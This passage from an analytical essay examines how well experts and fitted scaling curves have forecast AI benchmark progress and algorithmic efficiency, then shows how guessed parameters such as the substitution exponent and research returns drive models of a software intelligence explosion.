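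The distance of the extrapolation may matter even more. A log-linear response and a power law are nearly indistinguishable over a tenfold increase, so two experts who disagree about which is right could both pass a test made of tenfold questions and then give very different forecasts for a much larger increase. The interviewer can hide more of the larger models and ask about increases of 10, 100 and 1,000 times. If results fall outside an expert's ranges more often as the increase grows, her ranges widen too slowly, and the forecaster should widen them further for larger increases. Even the 1,000-fold questions cover only three orders of magnitude, while a forecast such as Greenblatt's covers six.

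### Can researchers predict experiments?

Seed questions are most useful if at least some experts can predict results in their own field. The experts who forecast METR's trial with software developers got even the direction of the effect wrong, but that was one result from an unusual setting. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asking which of two research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks.

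One study took pairs of ideas and their results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs to train a model and 1,585 to test it. To compare the model with people, the study used 45 pairs from five topics in language processing and recruited five researchers for each topic, most of whom had published on it. The researchers read descriptions of both ideas without the results and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

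| Forecaster | Correct, of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a search tool | 29 | 64.4% |

The researchers did no better than a coin toss. On average, each agreed with the majority on 75 percent of pairs, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, so the researchers seem to have had little common knowledge to draw on. The best-researcher figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked those people using the same 45 answers. The model beat the majority by only seven pairs, so luck could explain much of its lead.

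The evidence for the model is stronger on the full test set, where it was right 77 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance without this training, even with the same search tool. To guard against leakage of the results, Wen and colleagues used test pairs with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended and let it search only for earlier papers. They also dropped three human answers from people who had already read both papers. On 35 ideas whose results nobody had published, the model was right 63.6 percent of the time. The model could also have scored well by choosing the newer idea, since papers usually report that their own method wins, but it was about as accurate when the older idea had won.

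Later work found similar results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on results from public leaderboards and found that they matched or beat frontier models at this kind of comparison. It covered only language processing and didn't test whether the forecasts help people choose which ideas to pursue.

These results bear on a disagreement in Forethought's interviews, where one researcher thought that competent people already choose their experiments well. If experts can't tell which of two published ideas will work better, better choices could speed up research without more compute. But choosing between finished ideas is only part of the job. A forced choice also doesn't show whether the researchers knew they were guessing, and someone who is right half the time and says so is perfectly calibrated. Asking the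 same people for a 90 percent range for the gap between the two scores would test their calibration, and would be closer to what a panel on scaling exponents must estimate.

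## How have such estimates compared with later results?

Seed questions test a forecaster before the real answer is known. Forecasts can also be checked once the real answer arrives. Since 2021, several contests have recorded forecasts of benchmark scores and compared them with the results, and AI progress has mostly exceeded the forecasts. A benchmark forecast depends on more than a scaling exponent, and for most of these contests we can't tell which part of the forecast was wrong, so the results don't establish that experts guess exponents too low.

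### What a missed forecast can mean

Suppose a forecaster expects developers to double training compute four times in two years, and expects each doubling to add 5 points to a test score. She predicts a gain of 20 points. Developers in fact double compute eight times, and the score rises by 40. She predicted only half the gain, although her estimate of the response was exactly right. Other mistakes would have produced the same miss:

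| | Doublings | Points per doubling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Only resource growth was wrong | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Only the response was wrong | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Both were wrong | 5 | 8 | 40 |

Errors can also cancel. If she had expected eight doublings at 2.5 points each, and developers had managed four at 5 points each, her forecast of 20 points would have been exactly right even though both her estimates were off by a factor of two.

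Let $S$ be the starting score, $n$ the number of doublings and $b$ the points per doubling, with a prime for what actually happened. Then

$$\text{miss} = (S' - S) + b\,(n' - n) + n'\,(b' - b)$$

The first term is included because some forecasters don't know the current record. The second is the error about resource growth, and the third is the error about the response. When a forecast gets both growth and response wrong, this version includes their joint effect in the third term. For a power law, the same sum works with the logarithm of the outcome in place of the score.

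To calculate the terms, someone has to record the expected number of doublings along with the forecast, and later find out how much compute the record-setting model used. A new technique that raises scores without extra arithmetic counts as unexpected resource growth if the resource is defined as effective compute, but as an unexpectedly strong response if it is defined as physical compute.

### Four benchmarks, from 2021 to 2023

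In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

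| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind limited how wide some of those distributions could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90 percent range, but he didn't think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no limits on the distribution's shape. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile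 of that distribution.

The MATH forecast missed by so much largely because of when the question closed. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, that same day. The previous record was about 7 percent, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. The forecasters still underestimated progress, since they had not expected a score just above 50 percent until 2025, but one reading a year is a poor measure of how fast scores are rising when they rise in jumps.

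Neither compute growth nor the response to it explains most of that jump. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) reports from Minerva's published results that a version 8.7 times as large scored 7 points higher, or a little over 2 points per doubling of size. At that rate, a rise of 43 points would take about 19 doublings. Minerva had also trained on far more mathematics, wrote out its reasoning step by step, and took a majority vote over many attempts at each problem. The vote alone added almost 17 points at both sizes. The forecasters' error was mostly a failure to foresee new methods, so a better exponent for training compute would hardly have helped them.

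On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0 percent in December 2021, only 3 points above the forecast. The remaining 7.5 points of the miss came with Chinchilla, which used the same physical compute as Gopher. Using the factor of 2.3 from the later refit, Chinchilla had 1.2 more doublings of effective compute, which the forecasters may not have expected. These 7.5 points can therefore be an error about the response or about resource growth, depending on whether resources are measured in physical or effective compute.

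Steinhardt thought that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) goes further and reports that AI experts systematically underestimated progress in this experiment. But nobody had recorded the experts' forecasts in the first year. Steinhardt based his view on his own expectations, conversations, and a remark that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities.

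He then asked researchers to register forecasts, and registered his own in July 2022 after a one-hour exercise with his group. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) gives the outcome:

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt, or slightly better in his opinion. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Steinhardt got 74.2 percent by using the better of two existing models' scores on each part of the exam. Hypermind's forecast was below that, so it implied that nobody would combine known methods within a year.

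His reasoning is more informative than his score, because he had written down where he expected the MATH gains to come from. A year later he guessed where they had come from:

| Source of gain on MATH | Expected in 2022 | Guessed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to combine several attempts | 8 points, perhaps 25 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
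| Better balance of model size and data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
| More training data overall | not considered | 2 |

The forecast came close partly because its errors offset each other. He had expected better ways of combining attempts to contribute most, but the one that appeared used training data that the rules excluded. The three rows for the main training run came to 11 points, compared with the 6 he had listed. Even that difference doesn't test his view of the response to scale, because the new record used GPT-4, whose size OpenAI hadn't published. He couldn't tell whether the model was larger than he expected or whether size mattered more than he expected.

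### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

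By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. For the AI benchmarks, it gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
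| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these aren't four independent tests. A single cause, such as faster growth in training budgets or the arrival of reasoning models, would make a forecaster miss several at once.

Some of the early error was in the forecasters' starting point. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for accuracy on MATH in 2024 was 55 percent, although Minerva had just reached 50.3 percent. Steinhardt concluded that they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran out of time, and noted that they raised their forecasts substantially in the final stage. An interviewer can prevent this error by showing every forecaster the current record.

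Across all subjects, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions favoured such rules, because the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

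The participants were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Adjusting all of the group's estimates towards faster progress would have made these two less accurate.

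Accuracy on the resolved questions was also not associated with any particular view of long-run risk. This is a reason to be cautious about using seed questions about 2024 to weight experts' forecasts for 2070.

### Algorithmic progress as a separate forecast

The tournament is unusually useful because it also asked about the resources. Participants forecast spending on the largest AI experiment, the price of computing, and how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, converted the efficiency forecasts into yearly rates and compared them with the values in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which extend past trends. The later figures below come from Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

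| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Orders of magnitude a year | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024 to 2030 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Experts, 2024 to 2030 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's default, 80% interval | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, language models | 0.54 (0.3 to 1.6) | 3.5 (2 to 37) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, frontier scale, 2012 to 2023 | about 0.35 | 2.2 |
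| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small models | under 0.18 | under 1.5 |

Hadshar writes that neither group's range overlaps Epoch AI's. This is true of a second Epoch range quoted in the same post, 0.35 to 0.75, but the experts' range slightly overlaps Epoch's default range in the table. The participants' ranges are also narrower than their real uncertainty, because they were calculated by comparing low forecasts for 2024 with low forecasts for 2030, and high forecasts with high forecasts. The slowest growth a person thinks possible would start from a high value in 2024 and end at a low one in 2030.

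The participants' forecasts were probably too low for frontier language models, since the central estimates of 0.35 and 0.54 are well above both groups' ranges. But the question was about reaching a 2012 level of accuracy on one image test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, mainly because the advantage of transformers over older designs grows with compute. The gains that also appear in small models came to less than a factor of 100 in eleven years, which fits the superforecasters' range well. That evidence is about language models, so it only suggests that the forecasts might hold for a small image classifier.

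Some participants expected slow progress because they doubted that anyone would keep working on this problem. OpenAI's public leaderboard for it had received no submissions. Their answers therefore partly reflect how popular they expected the benchmark to be, whereas Epoch AI's model requires a rate for AI as a whole. The samples were also small, with 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts on these questions. Only 5 to 7 of the experts specialised in AI.

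The spending forecasts were more clearly wrong. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to $50 million in 2022, before the tournament had ended. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, found that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing a dollar buys was already outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range for 2024. Some participants had started from outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that computing would become more expensive.

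These inputs show how much of the benchmark error could come from misjudging resource growth alone. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, the price of computing halves every 4.1 years, and the compute needed for a given result halves every 1.6 years. Together these give about one doubling of effective compute a year. The trends Epoch AI extended give about two from spending and algorithms, before counting cheaper chips. As in the invented case of four doublings against eight, someone with the superforecasters' expectations would predict about half the true gain, even if they knew exactly how capability responds to effective compute. The comparison is loose because the superforecasters' rates for spending and prices are averages up to 2050, and the forecasters may have expected faster growth at first.

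Resource growth explains much less of the disagreement about the long run. Epoch AI's model with its own inputs gives a 76 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. With the superforecasters' inputs, it still gives 53 percent. Asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75 percent. Most of the gap remains after they have been granted their own view of spending and algorithms, so it must concern how much compute such a system needs or what the system would do to the economy. (The survey defined transformative AI as economic output rising more than 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. The same people gave a 13 percent chance to artificial general intelligence, which suggests that many doubted the economic step.)

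A rate of algorithmic progress also differs from the exponent r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year. If cumulative research effort doubles every year, r is 1.33, and if it doubles every two years, r is 2.7. The tournament didn't ask how fast research effort would grow, so an error in the forecast rate could reflect a wrong belief about r or about that growth. Estimates of how experiment compute affects the speed of research have no track record, because none of these contests asked how fast research would go with a different compute budget.

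### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Later forecasts have a more mixed record. An AI Digest survey asked people to predict AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts were close to the results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench. On Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, the median forecast was about 20 points too low. The survey was partly meant to track views like those behind AI 2027, so it may have attracted people who expected fast progress. If so, their greater accuracy is little evidence of whether experts in general have improved.

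The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The fourth wave, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, asked about AI research and building very large data centres. It included a forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. The Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

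Asking about data centres in the same wave helps separate the two errors, since an analyst can check whether people who expect more construction also expect higher scores. It still doesn't isolate how scores respond to compute, because a score depends on the compute behind one particular model, and a company can use a data centre for research or for serving customers. To isolate that response, the panel would have to ask what a model trained with a stated amount of compute would score.

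In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* added questions about METR's time horizon, including the length of task that a system completes 80 percent of the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasts of longer horizons cannot be scored properly. The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the better-known 50 percent horizon, which makes it less likely to exceed that limit.

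Forecasts of task horizons also combine growth in compute with the response to that growth. The figures cited earlier were a slope of 0.454 for task length against training compute within a model family, and Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute grew about 15-fold in 2025. Combining these figures gives a horizon doubling time of about seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, which means about twice as many doublings occurred as the forecast implied. Either effective compute grew by much more than 15-fold, or the slope measured in two model families from 2024 is too low for reasoning models. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without compute figures from the developers.

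Individual forecasters have continued to underestimate progress on software tasks. The same Redwood Research post says that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly above its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. The second surprise is more informative than the first, because a forecaster who had fully adjusted would be about as likely to overestimate the next model as to underestimate it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the 50 percent time horizon for the end of 2026 that already looked clearly too conservative in early March. Most of the year's compute growth hadn't happened by then, so the forecaster probably misjudged the level or pace that systems had already reached.

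People who publish such reviews are often those who found the results striking, so a broader sample is a useful check. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved Metaculus questions about AI. It cites a 2021 review of 64 such questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts tended to predict faster progress than occurred. Underestimation of progress is well documented for language-model benchmarks since 2021, but not for every kind of question about AI.

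### Curves fitted to smaller models

Developers can avoid the problem of attribution by choosing the amount of compute themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. OpenAI also predicted fairly closely how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI knew how much compute GPT-4 would use, so a miss could only have come from its estimate of how performance responds to compute.

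Predictions were less reliable for some other tasks. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of programming problems. The Hindsight Neglect test asks a model to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance on this test had fallen as size increased, so a curve fitted to their results would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

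*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024), an outside study, tested similar curves on models from many developers, covering eleven architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. When the curves were used to predict performance at ten times more compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. An expert who gives a range of plus or minus 5 points for a single task after a tenfold increase is therefore claiming to predict far more accurately than a fitted curve.

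Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, allowed model families to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. They summarised each model's scores on standard tests as a few underlying abilities, which rise steadily with compute within a family. These abilities predicted performance on harder tasks. For example, GPT-4's performance as an agent could be predicted from simpler tests. The method suits forecasters who have test scores but no compute figures, but they learn less from it about the effect of compute, because it partly predicts test results from other test results.

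Performance on single tasks is hard to predict even though loss changes smoothly with scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced this difficulty, for multiple-choice tests, to how models spread probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.3. If it spreads the other 0.7 evenly over three wrong options, the right option is the most likely and the model scores a point. If it gives one wrong option 0.5, it scores nothing. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, and the loss contains no information about that.

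Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published results and found that task performance closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) and the 2026 work by Videau and colleagues also don't provide a single exponent that carries over from one task to another.

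Owen's 6-point error, compared with the contest forecasters' 10-point miss on MMLU, is not fair evidence that curves predict better than experts, because his curves used the actual compute of the larger models. The forecasters had to guess that compute, along with every new method of the next ten months. A fair test would give experts and curves the same seed questions about larger models, with the compute stated. The tournament's trend rule offers a fairer comparison of a different kind, since it used no information about the future that the participants lacked and still did better than most of them.

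### Experts and learning curves in energy

The closest large comparison comes from energy technology, where forecasters have Wright's law, a curve that closely resembles a scaling law. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. A 20 percent fall per doubling corresponds to an exponent of −0.32.

Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021), in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, collected experts' probability forecasts of future costs and made their own forecasts with four statistical models, some based on Wright's law and others on a steady fall in cost over time. They compared both sets of forecasts with costs observed in 2019 for six technologies, including solar and wind power, over periods of up to ten years.

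The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Both kinds of forecast still underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was policy and market changes across the whole energy sector, which neither the experts' forecasts nor the curves fitted to earlier data reflected.

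This is fairly strong evidence for using a fitted curve where a long record exists, and for widening an expert's range where none does. It is weaker evidence about who judges an exponent better, because a Wright's-law forecast also needs a forecast of production. An analyst can later separate errors in the exponent from errors in the production forecast by putting actual production into the old curve. If the predicted cost is then right, the exponent was sound and the industry grew faster than expected. The same check might show that the tournament's hydrogen forecasts missed in the other direction because producers built fewer plants than participants had assumed.

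Energy forecasters can run that check because manufacturers and governments have recorded costs and production for decades. The record for training compute is incomplete because some developers keep their figures private. To build a similar record for experiment compute, a laboratory would have to start logging how much compute each project used and what it achieved, and continue through several budget changes.

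## How much do guessed exponents change a forecast?

There are no records of how research speed responds to experiment compute, so modellers have to estimate that response from people's answers. The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by the group behind AI 2027, does this in some detail. It forecasts when AI systems will take over all the coding at an AI company, and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. Its forecast for full automation of coding is three to five years later than its predecessor's, and its makers say that changes to the modelling moved their views more than new evidence did.

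With Lifland's parameter values, the model's median time from automated coding to superintelligence is five years. Lifland himself expects two years and Kokotajlo one and a half, because both adjust the model's output for factors it leaves out.

### From answers to a curve

In the model, the rate at which a company gets experiments done depends on its coding labour L and its experiment compute C, both measured relative to today:

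$$X = \big[\alpha\,(C^{\zeta})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,(L^{\lambda})^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

This is a CES function like the one fitted earlier to the Slack poll. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well labour and compute replace each other. At zero the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas function, and the further ρ falls below zero, the more a shortage of one input holds back the other. The modellers' median for ρ is −0.155. The compute exponent ζ is 0.65, and the parallel-labour exponent λ is 0.5, so quadrupling the number of coders has the same effect as doubling their speed. The weight α sets how much compute matters today.

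Because nobody could sensibly answer a question about ρ, the modellers used judgements about the effects of a tenfold cut in experiment compute and of an unlimited supply of coding labour. Round figures from one modeller show how such answers determine the curve. He put the gain at most 15-fold from unlimited coding labour, about 2-fold from 100 times as many coders, and about 2.5-fold from ten times the compute.

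When labour is unlimited and ρ is negative, the labour term vanishes, leaving $\alpha^{1/\rho}$, which must equal 15. Combining this with the answer to the question on 100 times as many coders gives ρ as about −0.15 and α as about 0.66. The answer on compute then gives ζ as about 0.6. These values are close to the published ones, so three answers and a guess for λ are enough to draw the whole curve, including parts that nobody was asked about.

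The answer about unlimited labour is by far the least certain, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 201 times. Surprisingly little follows from that range at first. Keeping α at 0.66 and changing only the ceiling gives:

| Ceiling from unlimited coders | ρ | Speed with 100 times the coders | Speed with a million times the coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.61 | × 1.6 | × 2.0 |
| 15 | −0.155 | × 2.0 | × 5.2 |
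| 201 | −0.08 | × 2.1 | × 7.2 |

Raising the ceiling from 15 to 201 makes research only 1.4 times as fast, even with a million times the coders. A low ceiling matters more because the company soon reaches it. The answer about ten times the compute deserves more attention than its narrower range suggests, because it affects the forecast from the first year. The gain of 2.5 is the reciprocal of the 0.4 that AI 2027 used for a tenfold cut, so the newer model still relies on a figure that its makers had adjusted by hand.

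### How high is the ceiling?

The dispute over ρ matters most to people who expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any new hardware. If compute caps the speed of research, that acceleration must eventually stop. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the maximum speed with equal weights on labour and compute (α = 0.5). The maximum is $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's speed, or 32 times for a ρ of −0.2 and about 5.7 times for a ρ of −0.4.

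| ρ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI argued for an exponent of −0.4, which it borrowed from a 2014 study of American manufacturing because it had no estimate for AI research. It concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought thinks the true value is probably between −0.2 and 0. It objects that such studies observe the ratio of labour to capital varying by about a factor of two, whereas this forecast involves changes of several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually find ways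 of working that suit whatever they have plenty of.

These are good reasons not to trust −0.4, but they don't establish −0.2. Forethought arrives at −0.2 mainly by judging the ceiling on speed. It considers a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, given the many ways abundant AI labour could make experiments smaller and better. That approach is sensible, but the answer is still a guess about a situation nobody has been in. The AI Futures interval for the ceiling, 2 to 201, covers nearly everything that either side believes. With equal weights, the ends of that interval correspond to a ρ of −1 and of −0.13.

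From the table, the difference between −0.2 and 0 appears to matter sooner than Forethought says. With a thousand times the labour, research goes 32 times as fast at 0 and only 10 times as fast at −0.2, but Forethought says the difference matters little until labour has grown about a hundred thousand times. The weight matters too, although Forethought treats it as less important. At the AI Futures value of −0.155, the ceiling is 88 with equal weights and 15 with a weight of 0.66 on compute.

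Forethought credits Greenblatt with a toy example in which infinitely many AI researchers do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, replacing the chips altogether. The example shows that a negative ρ, and the ceiling it implies, can't be right in the absolute limit. It has almost no bearing on a real company, whose AI researchers run on the same chips and would use far more of them to do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads than to run it directly.

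Forethought's strongest argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to research then grow together, so neither is fixed and able to limit progress. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. That decline may have happened in the world as a whole but not at the leading companies, which may have raised their spending on experiments along with spending on flagship models.

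In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used company data to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute replace each other well if σ is above 1 and poorly if it is below 1. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will shift strongly towards compute. Whitfill and Wu measured that shift at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

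| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Standard error | Labour and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | replace each other easily |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | hardly replace each other |

The answer to the practical question can therefore reverse depending on the specification. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

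Neither number should change anyone's forecast much. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant share causes no problem in the first specification. The second also controls for training compute, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation and the estimate comes from how headcounts changed with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this specification could be badly wrong if the share has changed. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of about nine to one rather than the assumed one to three.

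### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Whether research speeds up once AI systems do it depends on r, the returns to software research. Suppose compute is fixed and the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice the effort of the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the time stays the same. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times the effort of the last, and the doubled workforce finishes it in about 70 percent of the time. If r is one half, each doubling takes four times the effort and twice the time.

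Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write this as

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,p\,(1/r - 1)}$$

where T is the time a doubling takes. The exponent p is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and because compute doesn't grow with the workforce. It doesn't affect the threshold, only how quickly progress speeds up or slows down on either side of it. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so their range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. They think acceleration is likely, at about 60 percent.

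Their median starts from a measurement. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research input. The rest is adjustment:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | 3 |
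| No larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

The second row doubles r as a compromise between experiments that suggested a factor of 1.7 and productivity studies that suggested 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 gives a final r of 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold, while 2.5 gives 1.5. Leaving out both upward adjustments would give about 0.4, and leaving out all three downward ones would give 4. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 therefore looks reasonable, but the median seems sensitive to the choice of a single factor.

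Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that r then declines to zero as software approaches its physical limits. The table below shows how many years of software progress, at the recent pace of one doubling every three months, their procedure gives for the first year. The calculations use a p of 0.3, from their median values, and a limit 40 doublings away. Each row changes one guess and keeps the other at its median.

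| Guess that changes | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting r (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1.9 | 6.2 | 10 |
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

With an r of 3.6, software reaches the assumed limit in under four months, so the limit alone determines the figure of 10 years of progress. An r of exactly 1, the threshold, gives 5.0 years. Moving r from just below the threshold to just above it therefore changes progress in the first year only slightly, though it determines whether progress is speeding up or slowing down by the end of that year. Even an r far below the threshold gives almost two years of progress in one, mostly because of the initial speed-up. For a forecast of the year after automation, the initial speed-up therefore matters as much as r.

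Other estimates of r fall on the explosive side, but not by much. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. One weakness is that compute grew throughout the historical record, so estimating r for a world where compute stops growing requires an adjustment like the two in the table of steps.

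### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

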